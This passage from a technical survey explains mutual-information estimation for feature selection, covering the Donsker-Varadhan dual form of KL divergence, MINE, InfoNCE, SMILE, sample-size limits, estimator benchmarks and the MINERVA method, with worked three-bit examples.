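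*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), a much larger independent test, produced different results. It compared 15 methods, including random selection, on 71 real datasets, with five limits on the number of features. It used five predictors, from a linear model to a recent pretrained model for tabular data. Ranking features by their individual mutual information came second in predictive performance, and mRMR finished outside the top four. The rest of the top four were two methods based on decision trees, and the F-test, a classical test that scores each feature separately by its linear relation to the outcome or by how much its average differs between classes.

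Individual mutual information and the F-test were also the only strong performers that ranked high on both stability and validity. To measure validity, Schäfer and colleagues added random noise features to each dataset and checked how many of the selected features were real. Koller and Sahami's Markov blanket method did worse on this test than random selection, possibly because it removes features that duplicate others, which often include real features but never independent noise.

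Schäfer and colleagues did not test JMI, CIFE or CMIM, so their results do not overturn the recommendation of JMI. But they suggest that correcting for redundancy helps less on ordinary tables than one might expect from the theory. The limits on the number of selected features may partly explain this. On datasets with up to 100 features, the limits ranged from a sixth to five-sixths of the total, and a few redundant choices do little harm when many features can be selected. The benchmark also excludes artificial datasets like MADELON, which would be a harder test for a ranking of single features because its useful features have to be judged together.

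## The dual form of Kullback-Leibler divergence and the bounds it gives

The full conditional score is hard to estimate because it depends on the probability of every combination of feature values. The dual form of KL divergence avoids these probabilities by using two averages of a function of the data, called the critic. Every critic gives a lower bound on the divergence, and the best critic gives the divergence itself. Estimating mutual information therefore means searching for a good critic, such as a neural network trained on samples.

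### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

The best-known dual form comes from *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. IV* by Donsker and Varadhan (1983), a paper in probability theory. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same values,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T}\big]\Big\}.$$

The critic $T$ assigns a number to each observation. The supremum is the least upper bound on the values reached by critics for which both expectations are finite. The first term grows when $T$ is high on observations that are common under $P$, and the second subtracts more when $T$ is high on observations that are common under $Q$. A good critic is therefore high where $P$ gives more probability than $Q$ and low where it gives less. For mutual information, an observation is a pair $(x,y)$, $P$ is the joint distribution and $Q$ is the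 product of the marginal distributions of $x$ and $y$.

The formula is standard in the theory of large deviations, which studies rare events. According to *Tighter Variational Representations of f-Divergences via Restriction to Probability Measures* (Ruderman, Reid and colleagues, 2012), learning theorists rediscovered it and called it the compression lemma.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, give a short proof. Take any critic $T$ and use it to reweight $Q$:

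$$g(x) = \frac{e^{T(x)}\,q(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T}\big].$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities sum to one, so they form a distribution $G$. Taking logarithms gives $T = \log(g/q) + \log Z$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \log Z = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{g(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The left-hand side is the value of the formula for this critic. Subtracting it from the true divergence leaves

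$$D(P\,\|\,Q) - \big(\mathbb{E}_P[T]-\log Z\big) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} - \log\frac{g(x)}{q(x)}\right] = D(P\,\|\,G).$$

The shortfall is itself a KL divergence, so it is never negative, and no critic can give too high a value. It is zero only when $G$ equals $P$, which means that

$$T^*(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + C$$

for some constant $C$. Any constant will do, because adding one raises both terms of the formula by the same amount.

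In some cases no critic reaches the supremum. If the outcome $y$ always equalled the bit $a$, the mutual information would be $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, but the log ratio would be minus infinity for pairs that never occur together. A critic of 0 when the bits match and −5 when they don't gives 0.686 nats, and lowering the −5 further brings the value arbitrarily close to 0.693. If instead a value has positive probability under $P$ but zero probability under $Q$, raising the critic there increases the first term without limit and leaves the second unchanged, so the supremum is infinite, as is the divergence in the original definition.

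Searching for the best critic also produces an estimate of the ratio $p/q$. Park and Pardalos (2021), in *Deep Data Density Estimation through Donsker-Varadhan Representation*, use this by setting $Q$ to the uniform distribution. The best critic is then the log density of the data plus a constant, and they train a network to approximate it.

### The formula on one bit and the outcome

In the three-bit example, $y$ matches $a$ with probability 0.7. The joint distribution gives probability 0.35 to each of the two matching pairs and 0.15 to each of the other two, while the product distribution gives 0.25 to each pair. The mutual information is 0.119 bits, or 0.082 nats. This section uses nats because the formula contains $e^T$.

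Consider a critic that is 0.847 when $a=y$ and 0 otherwise, where 0.847 is $\log(0.7/0.3)$. The two terms are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_P[T] &= 0.7\times 0.847 = 0.593,\\ \log\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^T\big] &= \log\big(0.5\times 2.333 + 0.5\times 1\big) = \log 1.667 = 0.511.\end{aligned}$$

Their difference is 0.082 nats, the true value. The log ratio is 0.336 for a match and −0.511 for a mismatch. The critic is 0.511 higher in both cases, so it is one of the best critics.

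Now suppose the critic's value for a match is 2.197, which is $\log 9$. Reweighting the product distribution by this critic produces a distribution in which the bits match 90% of the time. The formula gives −0.071 nats, which is 0.154 below the true mutual information. This gap is the divergence of a 70:30 coin from a 90:10 coin. A critic that is 0 everywhere gives a higher bound, 0. Negative lower bounds are valid but useless, because mutual information can't be negative.

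The formula remains a lower bound when the search covers only some critics, because none of them can be better than the best critic overall. Ahuja (2019), in *Estimating Kullback-Leibler Divergence Using Kernel Machines*, searches over kernel functions, which are weighted sums of similarities to the sample points. This makes the search a convex problem, so it has no poor local optima. Neural networks are a more flexible family, but searching over them can end in a poor local optimum.

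### Why the formula is called dual

The word "dual" refers to two ways of describing a convex curve, by its points or by its tangent lines. The curve never goes below any of its tangent lines and touches each of them, so its height at any point is that of the highest tangent line there.

With $Q$ fixed in the example, the divergence is a convex function of $m$, the probability of a match under $P$. It is zero at $m=0.5$, where the bits are independent, and rises to 0.693 nats at $m=0$ and $m=1$. The formula for a fixed critic gives a straight line, because its first term is linear in $m$ and its second does not involve $P$. For the critic with value 0.847 on a match, the line is $0.847m - 0.511$. It touches the curve at $m=0.7$ and lies below it elsewhere. At $m=0.9$, the line gives 0.252, while the true divergence is 0.368. Other critics give the tangent lines at other points.

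The general tool is the convex conjugate. For a function $F$, it is

$$F^*(v) = \sup_u\{uv - F(u)\}.$$

Among the lines with slope $v$ that never rise above $F$, the highest is $uv - F^*(v)$. If $F$ is convex and meets a mild continuity condition, taking the conjugate twice returns the original function:

$$F(u) = \sup_v\{uv - F^*(v)\}.$$

For KL divergence, the distribution $P$ replaces $u$, the critic $T$ replaces $v$, and $\mathbb{E}_P[T]$ replaces the product $uv$. The conjugate is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_P[T] - D(P\,\|\,Q)$ over all distributions $P$. By the proof above, this difference equals $\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T] - D(P\,\|\,G)$, which is largest when $P=G$. The conjugate is therefore $\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$, and substituting it into the last equation gives the Donsker-Varadhan formula.

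### The second form

A different formula results from applying the conjugate to one probability ratio at a time. Write $r = p/q$, so that $D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[r\log r]$. The function $u\log u$ is convex. To find its conjugate, maximise $uv - u\log u$ over $u$. The derivative is zero at $u=e^{v-1}$, and the maximum is also $e^{v-1}$. Therefore

$$r\log r = \sup_v\{rv - e^{v-1}\}.$$

Choosing a separate $v$ for each observation is the same as choosing a critic $T$. Averaging under $Q$, and using $\mathbb{E}_Q[rT]=\mathbb{E}_P[T]$, gives

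$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sup_T\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[T] - \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T-1}\big]\Big\}.$$

Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, derive this result as the supremum of $\mathbb{E}_P[\log g]-\mathbb{E}_Q[g]+1$ over positive functions $g$. The best $g$ is the ratio $p/q$. Substituting $g=e^{T-1}$ gives the version above, whose best critic is $1+\log(p/q)$, with no free constant. Sreekumar and Goldfeld (2021), in *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences*, set $f=T-1$ and use $\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f-1]$, for which the best $f$ is exactly $\log(p/q)$.

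The derivation also works for other convex functions in place of $u\log u$. Each one defines an f-divergence, so the second form is also called the f-divergence form. For example, $|u-1|$ gives the total variation distance. Its dual form is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]$ over functions $f$ with values between −1 and 1. For $a$ and $y$, the best such function is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which gives a distance of 0.4.

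For the same critic, the second form of KL divergence is never tighter than the first. Both start with $\mathbb{E}_P[T]$, but the first form subtracts $\log Z$ and the second subtracts $Z/e$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$ as before. The line $Z/e$ is tangent to the curve $\log Z$ at $Z=e$ and lies above it everywhere else, so the second form subtracts at least as much.

The critic worth 0.847 has $Z=1.667$. The first form subtracts 0.511, while the second subtracts $1.667/e=0.613$ and gives

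$$0.593 - 0.613 = -0.020\text{ nats}.$$

This critic captures the relationship between $a$ and $y$ perfectly, but it is off by a constant for the second form. Adding a constant $c$ to the critic multiplies $Z$ by $e^c$, and the two forms agree when the new $Z$ equals $e$. This requires $c=1-\log 1.667=0.489$. The corrected critic is 1.336 for a match and 0.489 for a mismatch, and the second form then gives $1.082-1=0.082$ nats.

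| Critic if $a=y$ | Critic if $a\neq y$ | First form (nats) | Second form (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.368 |
| 0.400 | 0 | 0.060 | −0.178 |
| 0.847 | 0 | 0.082 | −0.020 |
| 2.197 | 0 | −0.071 | −0.301 |
| 0.336 | −0.511 | 0.082 | −0.286 |
| 1.336 | 0.489 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

The same repair works for any critic. The constant $1-\log Z$ maximises the second form and makes it exactly equal to the first. A constant can't repair other errors, so even with its best constant, the critic worth 2.197 gives only −0.071.

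The Donsker-Varadhan formula is therefore the second form with the constant optimised. *Optimizing Variational Representations of Divergences and Accelerating their Statistical Estimation* (2020) treats this optimisation as one case of a general procedure for tightening the dual form of any f-divergence. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) also derives a tighter form for the whole family, with a similar constant.

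Ruderman and colleagues explain the difference through the conjugate. The second form does not require the probabilities in $P$ to sum to one, so its conjugate is a supremum over all non-negative weightings. This is at least as large as the supremum over proper distributions, and the bound is looser because the dual form subtracts the conjugate. They tested the tighter form with kernel critics, using the estimated ratio to weight the samples from $Q$. The tighter form forces these weights to sum to one, whereas the earlier kernel method of Nguyen and colleagues only requires them to be non-negative. The tighter form gave better estimates of KL divergence in the experiments.

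This advantage depends on the family of critics. If adding a constant to any critic in the family gives another critic in the family, the two forms have the same maximum. This is true of a neural network whose output layer includes an adjustable constant. Any difference between the two forms must then come from training or from the limited number of samples.

### Predicting the outcome

A model that predicts $y$ from $x$ can also supply a critic. Suppose the model gives the outcome a probability $q(y\mid x)$, and set

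$$T(x,y) = \log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

This critic is high when the model gives the outcome more probability than it has on average. Under the product distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^T\big] = \sum_{x,y}p(x)\,p(y)\,\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y)} = \sum_x p(x)\sum_y q(y\mid x) = 1,$$

because the model's probabilities sum to one for every input. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so only the first term of the Donsker-Varadhan formula remains:

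$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x)\big] + H(Y).$$

This is the conditional-likelihood bound. The first term on the right is the usual training objective. The gap between the bound and the true information is $\mathbb{E}\big[D(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,q(y\mid x))\big]$, the misfit term from Brown and colleagues' likelihood analysis.

A model that assigns probability 0.7 to $y=a$ has an average log probability of −0.611. Adding the outcome's entropy of 0.693 nats gives 0.082, the true information. A model that assigns probability 0.9 to $y=a$ is overconfident, and the same sum gives −0.071. The critics with values 0.847 and 2.197 give the same two results, because each differs from the corresponding model's critic only by a constant.

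Barber and Agakov derived the bound in *The IM Algorithm* before it was used with neural networks. It follows directly from the fact that KL divergence is never negative. They were studying noisy communication channels, where a sender encodes a message and a receiver tries to decode it. Their algorithm alternates between improving the decoder with the encoder fixed and improving the encoder with the decoder fixed, and both steps raise the same bound.

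Explainers trained by prediction have a similar structure. *Learning to Explain*, by Chen and colleagues, trains a selector that chooses which features to keep and a predictor that estimates the outcome from them. This training maximises a Donsker-Varadhan bound with the critic $\log\big(q(y\mid x_S)/p(y)\big)$, which can depend only on the kept features and must come from probabilities that sum to one. The bound also includes the outcome's entropy, but training can ignore it because it does not depend on the selector or the predictor.

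Because the explainer maximises a bound and not the information itself, a weak predictor can change which features the explainer selects. In the three-bit example, the pairs $a,b$ and $a,c$ each carry 0.184 nats about $y$. Suppose the predictor is a logistic regression with a separate weight for each bit. It can represent the correct probabilities for $a$ and $b$, since the evidence from two agreeing bits adds up and the evidence from two disagreeing bits cancels out, so the bound for this pair is the full 0.184 nats. For $a$ and $c$, the correct probabilities require a large weight on $a$ when $c=1$ and no weight when $c=0$, but the model has only one weight for $a$. Its best fit ignores $c$, and the bound falls to 0.082 nats. An explainer with this predictor would select $a$ and $b$, although the other pair is just as informative.

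Another bound can show how much information there is to explain. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, describe an upper bound for cases in which the conditional distribution $p(y\mid x)$ is known. For any distribution $s(y)$ over outcomes,

$$I(X;Y) \le \mathbb{E}\big[D(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,s(y))\big],$$

with equality when $s(y)=p(y)$. When the outcome comes from a model, its output probabilities are known for every full input. If a model has learned the three-bit rule exactly, a guess of 60:40 for $s$ gives an upper bound of 0.388 nats, and the correct 50:50 gives 0.368, the total information. A lower bound of 0.184 on an explanation therefore means that it preserves at least half of what the inputs reveal about the model's output.

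### What each bound needs

A predictor-based critic is restricted, but the restriction doesn't have to make the bound looser. Any critic can become a predictor by normalising it separately for each input:

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{T(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p(y)\,e^{T(x,y)}.$$

If we put this predictor into the conditional-likelihood bound, the entropy cancels against the average of $\log p(y)$ and leaves $\mathbb{E}[T]-\mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)]$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

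$$\mathbb{E}[T]-\mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[T]-\log\mathbb{E}[Z(x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[T]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z(x)]}{e}.$$

The three expressions are, in order, the conditional-likelihood bound, which corrects the critic's level separately for each input; the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which makes one correction for all inputs; and the second form, which makes none. Poole and colleagues derive all three as above, but with the roles of $x$ and $y$ exchanged.

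If we take the critic that gives 0.847 for a match and add 1 whenever $a=1$, the first bound is still 0.082 nats, because normalising for each input removes a term that depends only on the input. The other two bounds fall to −0.038 and −0.047 nats. The free constant in the Donsker-Varadhan formula must be the same for every input, and a shift that varies with $a$ makes the bound looser.

| Bound | What it needs | Best critic or predictor |
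|---|---|---|
| Conditional-likelihood | Observed pairs, a predictor whose probabilities sum to one for each input, and the entropy of the outcome | $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$ |
| Donsker-Varadhan | Samples from the joint and product distributions, with an accurate average inside the logarithm | $T=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+C$ |
| Second form | Samples from the joint and product distributions | $T=1+\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$ |

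When the outcome is one of a few classes, the conditional-likelihood bound is the obvious choice, because normalising over ten classes takes a sum of only ten terms and the entropy can be estimated from the class frequencies. Sometimes the entropy is known by design, as when Barber and Agakov apply the bound to mobile phones that share a channel. Each of $M$ users sends one random bit, so the entropy is $M$ bits.

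If the entropy is unknown, the bound can't give an absolute amount of information, but it can still rank sets of features by how well they predict the same outcome, because the unknown entropy is the same for all of them. The need for a normalised predictor is harder to meet. When the outcome is an image or a long recording, the model has to spread its probability over a vast number of possibilities, and Poole and colleagues describe building such a model as a challenge in itself.

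The other two bounds need neither a normalised predictor nor the entropy, because the critic represents the ratio $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ directly. Observed pairs are samples from the joint distribution, and shuffling the outcomes among the inputs gives approximate samples from the product distribution. The critic can be any function that returns a number for each pair.

However, the Donsker-Varadhan formula can overestimate the information on average when sample averages replace the expectations. For the critic with the value 0.847, the exact second term is 0.511. If we estimate $\mathbb{E}_Q[e^T]$ from only two random pairs, the estimate is 1, 1.667 or 2.333, with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼. The average of its logarithm is 0.467, so the formula subtracts too little. Even with the first term exact, the average result is 0.126 nats, about 50% more than the true information. Larger samples reduce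 this error, but as Poole and colleagues point out, the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

The second form has no logarithm outside the average, so its sample estimate is correct on average for a critic chosen in advance. The estimate therefore remains a lower bound on average even with two pairs. However, training has to find the right constant for the critic as well as the right shape.

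## Estimating information from samples and selecting features with the estimate

Belghazi and colleagues estimate mutual information by training a neural network as the critic in the Donsker-Varadhan formula, a method they call MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator). MINE can handle many features at once, where a table of counts would be nearly empty, but it can overfit, and its errors grow quickly as the mutual information increases. *MINERVA* uses MINE to select features by giving each one an adjustable weight. When the outcome is a class, an older method avoids several of MINE's problems by fitting a simple predictor instead.

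### Training a critic on shuffled pairs

The critic is a neural network $T_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of $b$ observed pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, which are samples from the joint distribution.
2. Draw another $b$ outcomes $\bar y_i$ and attach them to the same inputs, or shuffle the outcomes already in the batch. These pairs stand in for samples from the product distribution.
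3. Apply the critic to both sets of pairs and calculate
$$V(\theta)=\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^b T_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\log\left(\frac1b\sum_{i=1}^b e^{T_\theta(x_i,\bar y_i)}\right).$$
4. Change $\theta$ slightly in the direction that increases $V$.

Training stops when $V$ no longer rises, and the final $V$ is the estimate.

The last step has a flaw when batches are small. The direction of the change is the gradient

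$$\nabla V=\frac1b\sum_i\nabla T_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\frac{\sum_i e^{T_\theta(x_i,\bar y_i)}\,\nabla T_\theta(x_i,\bar y_i)}{\sum_i e^{T_\theta(x_i,\bar y_i)}}.$$

Dividing the fraction's numerator and denominator by $b$ turns each into a sample average. Both averages are unbiased, but their ratio is biased, so training on many small batches can converge to the wrong critic.

For the bit $a$ and the outcome $y$ from the three-bit example, suppose a critic outputs $t$ when they match and 0 when they don't. With unlimited data, the gradient is $0.7-e^t/(e^t+1)$, which is zero at the best value, $t=0.847$. If each batch has only two shuffled pairs, the fraction becomes 0 when neither pair matches, $e^t/(e^t+1)$ when one does, and 1 when both do, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. At $t=0.847$ the fraction averages 0.6, so the gradient averages 0.1 and training keeps raising $t$.

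The average gradient reaches zero only at $t=2.197$, which gives the overconfident critic described earlier. The exact value of the formula for this critic is −0.071 nats, but its average $V$ over batches of two is 0.184 nats, more than twice the true information of 0.082 nats.

Belghazi and colleagues correct the gradient by replacing the denominator with a moving average over recent batches. If the moving average is accurate, the average gradient in the example is again zero at 0.847, even with two pairs per batch. The moving average always lags a little because the critic changes during training, but lowering the learning rate can make the remaining bias arbitrarily small. Belghazi and colleagues report that the correction improved results throughout their experiments. The second form of the divergence has no denominator in its gradient, so it doesn't need the correction.

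"Mutual Information Neural Estimation" compared MINE with KSG, a nearest-neighbour estimator that Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger published in 2004. For each example, KSG finds the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the joint space of $x$ and $y$, then counts how many examples lie within that distance in $x$ alone and in $y$ alone. If the variables are dependent, a larger share of the counted examples are close in both $x$ and $y$. On two correlated Gaussian variables, both methods gave estimates almost indistinguishable from the true value. When each variable had 20 dimensions, MINE's estimates were clearly closer.

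Belghazi and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches the true information, given a suitable network and enough samples. But the proof applies to the best critic in the family, and Ahuja points out that gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find it. In Ahuja's simulations, the kernel version of the estimator was more reliable than MINE on small datasets and about as good on large ones.

### Overfitting and rare events

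A large enough critic network can memorise its training examples. Continuous features rarely take exactly the same values twice, so the critic can learn which outcome belongs to each input, even if the features are pure noise. For a balanced binary outcome, the estimate would be 0.693 nats, the outcome's full entropy. Scoring the critic on examples it has not seen reveals this error, because the memorised links don't hold for new examples.

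Fresh examples don't solve a second problem, which McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, describe. The second term of the formula averages $e^T$, so very rare pairs with a high critic value can dominate it. If an event has probability $1/N$, a sample of $N$ pairs misses it at least a quarter of the time. Suppose the critic can reach a value of $F$ and is 0 on every shuffled pair in the sample. An unseen event of this kind could add $e^F/N$ to the true average. A cautious estimate has to allow for that, and so it can't exceed

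$$F-\log\frac{e^F}{N}=\log N.$$

McAllester and Stratos prove that the limit applies to any method, with or without a critic. Suppose someone knows $P$ exactly and has $N$ samples from $Q$. Compare $Q$ with the mixture

$$\tilde Q=\left(1-\frac1N\right)Q+\frac1N P.$$

The mixture $\tilde Q$ gives every value at least $1/N$ of its probability under $P$, so $D(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)$ is at most $\log N$. With probability at least a quarter, all $N$ draws from the mixture come from $Q$, and such a sample has the same distribution as $N$ draws from $Q$ alone. A method that is valid for the mixture therefore can't often give an estimate above $\log N$ on samples from $Q$, however large $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is.

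Their theorem for mutual information applies to any lower bound that holds with 99% confidence for every distribution. When computed from $N \ge 50$ samples, such a bound is below $2\log N+5$ nats with probability at least 96%. With 50,000 samples the limit is 26.6 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

The result contradicts a theorem in the MINE paper that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the largest value the critic can take. McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can be from the true average. The limit depends on the range of the quantity being averaged, and the proof used the range of $T$ instead of the range of $e^T$. With this corrected, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the critic's largest value.

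Sreekumar and Goldfeld show that if the densities are smooth enough and the data lie in a bounded region, the error of an estimate from a one-layer network with $k$ neurons and $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $k^{-1/2}+n^{-1/2}$. This was the first such bound for MINE to include both the error from the network's limited size and the error from the limited number of samples.

The logarithmic limit is usually harmless in feature selection. Features can't carry more information about the outcome than its entropy, which is 0.693 nats for two balanced classes and 2.303 for ten. In principle, a few dozen examples are enough to certify that much information. The limit matters for outcomes such as images or sentences, which can share hundreds of nats with the input.

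### Variance, contrastive estimators and clipping

Even a perfect critic gives unstable estimates when there is a lot of information. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, consider the exact ratio $r=p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))$, whose average under the product distribution is 1. Its variance there is

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r^2]-1=\mathbb{E}_P[r]-1\;\ge\;e^{I(X;Y)}-1.$$

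The equality holds because weighting $Q$ by $r$ gives $P$, and the inequality holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With $n$ samples, the variance of the sample average is at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$. At 10 nats and a batch size of 64, an estimate from the second form would have a standard deviation of at least 18.5 nats. The Donsker-Varadhan estimate has the same lower limit on its variance when the number of samples is large. Keeping the variance constant requires a batch size that grows exponentially with the information.

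Contrastive estimators are more stable. The best known, InfoNCE, comes from a 2018 method called contrastive predictive coding. It compares each input's own outcome with all $n$ outcomes in the batch, using a positive critic $f$:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{f(x_i,y_i)}{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n f(x_i,y_j)}.$$

The denominator contains the numerator divided by $n$, so the fraction can't exceed $n$ and the estimate can't exceed $\log n$. With a batch of 64, the estimate can't exceed 4.16 nats, or 6 bits. Larger batches raise this limit, but the number of critic evaluations grows with the square of the batch size.

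With the best critic and batches of two, InfoNCE averages 0.041 nats for $a$ and $y$, half the true 0.082. This average is a lower bound on the true value, unlike the average of the Donsker-Varadhan estimate from two shuffled pairs.

Song and Ermon propose another remedy, SMILE. It clips the critic to values between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, but only in the second term of the Donsker-Varadhan formula. With $\tau=5$, each shuffled pair contributes at most about 148 to the average, whereas the exact density ratio is often above 22,000 when the mutual information is 10 nats. On 20-dimensional Gaussian data, SMILE's variance was nearly two orders of magnitude lower than that of the second form, with similar bias.

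With clipping, the estimate may exceed the true information. One cannot train the critic by maximising the clipped formula, because raising the critic on observed pairs would increase the first term without limit while the second could not exceed $\tau$. Song and Ermon instead train it as a classifier that separates observed from shuffled pairs, and use the clipped formula only for the final estimate. *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021) notes that SMILE can still be unstable, since the first term is not clipped.

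*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) derives MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE as variants of one formula, the Donsker-Varadhan representation.

Song and Ermon also checked whether estimates have some basic properties of mutual information. For example, two independent copies of a pair of variables should have twice the information of one copy. They estimated the information between images and their top rows, first for one image and then for two unrelated images together. When the top rows covered much of the image, the ratio of the second estimate to the first was close to 1 instead of 2 for MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE. A method that modelled the image distributions directly gave a ratio of almost exactly 2, but its estimates for independent variables were not zero. An estimator can therefore rank some sets of features correctly and still be unreliable for adding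 up their information.

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating $H(Y)$ and $H(Y\mid X)$ separately, each from the loss of a trained model, and subtracting. The difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because both parts may be too high. They compared it with other estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian data, using batches of 128:

| Estimator | True value 4.13 nats | True value 18.41 nats | True value 106.29 nats |
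|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker-Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE, with corrected gradient | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Second form | 1.99 | 9.25 | 50.46 |
| InfoNCE | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

The comparison overstates every method's accuracy, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to come as close as possible to the known answer. The difference of entropies also used Gaussian models, the correct family for these data, though a version with the wrong family did about as well. When the outcome is a class, the difference of entropies is the conditional-likelihood bound.

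### Recent benchmarks

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) found no estimator that was best in every case. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than trained critics, especially when mutual information was high, and needed much less computation. More data helped the critics only up to a point. With a single variable on each side, MINE's average error fell from 1.92 with 100 samples to 1.42 with 2,000, but only to 1.36 with 10,000. The corresponding errors for InfoNCE were 3.07, 1.09 and 1.07.

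The tests with real images resemble feature selection more closely. Foresti and colleagues paired images that share only their class, so with ten classes the true information is at most 2.3 nats. The table shows the errors at that maximum. MINDE is a newer estimator based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It compares how well a model removes noise from $x$ with and without $y$ as an input.

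| Estimator | MNIST digits, raw pixels | CIFAR-10 photos, 16 learned features | CIFAR-10 photos, 512 learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Second form | 1.36 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | too slow | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| MINDE | 0.51 | 0.12 | numerical failure |
| KSG | too slow | 0.00 | too slow |

The learned features came from a network trained to classify the photos. The critics failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels, although in theory they should learn the relevant structure by themselves. Good estimates on compressed data therefore don't guarantee good ones on thousands of raw features, where feature selection would be most useful.

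MINDE did better with large amounts of information in many dimensions. On 64-dimensional Gaussian data, it recovered about 100 of 128 nats. When Foresti and colleagues transformed each variable to a uniform distribution, it recovered only about 50. Transforming features this way can therefore change the estimate without changing the true information.

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tested a modified contrastive estimator, InfoNCE-anchor, on Gaussian data, MNIST images and film reviews, with true mutual information ranging from 2 to 10 bits. InfoNCE-anchor tracked the true values more closely than the other neural estimators tested in all three domains. The batch size was 64, which limits plain InfoNCE estimates to at most 6 bits.

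### A weight for every feature

MINERVA searches for a subset without scoring subsets one by one. It multiplies each feature by a weight, passes the weighted features to a MINE critic, and trains the critic and the weights together. If $p$ is the list of weights and $p\odot X$ the weighted features, the loss to minimise is

$$\ell=-\hat I(p\odot X;Y)+c_1\frac{\|p\|_1}{\|p\|_2}+c_2\big(\|p\|_2-a)^2.$$

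Here $\hat I$ is the Donsker-Varadhan estimate, $\|p\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and $\|p\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The first penalty favours sparse weights. It equals $\sqrt{k}$ when $k$ weights are equal and the rest are zero, so it falls from 5.48 with 30 equal weights to 1.41 with two. Multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves this penalty unchanged, so the second penalty keeps their overall size near a target $a$.

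Training has two stages. The first fixes every weight at 1 and trains only the critic. The second starts from that critic and updates both the critic and the weights on the full loss. MINERVA then keeps the features whose weights are not zero, which in the experiments meant weights above 0.00001.

An example in which features matter only as a pair shows why the first stage is useful. Each of $d$ independent features takes one of $m$ values with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 if two particular features are equal and 0 otherwise. Whatever value one of them has, the other matches it with probability $1/m$. Each feature alone therefore carries no information. The pair determines the outcome completely, so its information is the outcome's entropy:

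$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\frac{m-1}{m}\log\frac{m}{m-1}+\frac1m\log m.$$

For $m=4$ this is $0.216+0.347=0.562$ nats. As with $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the example with a copy, scoring features separately misses the pair, and so does a forward search unless the search selects one of the two first by chance. A critic that receives all the features can learn the relation, but penalties applied from the start could shrink both weights before the critic has learned anything that would keep them large.

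The example also shows how strongly the selection depends on $c_1$. With $c_1=1$, as in the synthetic tests, going from two equal weights to one lowers the penalty by 0.414. At $m=4$ it also lowers the information by 0.562 nats, so the loss is lower with the pair. At $m=10$ the pair carries only 0.325 nats, so the loss is lower with a single useless feature.

That calculation assumes equal weights, but the loss doesn't require them. In principle, one weight could shrink almost to zero while the critic compensated, which would reduce the penalty without losing information. So the weights are informative only because a real network can't easily use very small inputs, and the selection depends partly on the threshold and on when training stops.

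### MINERVA's tests

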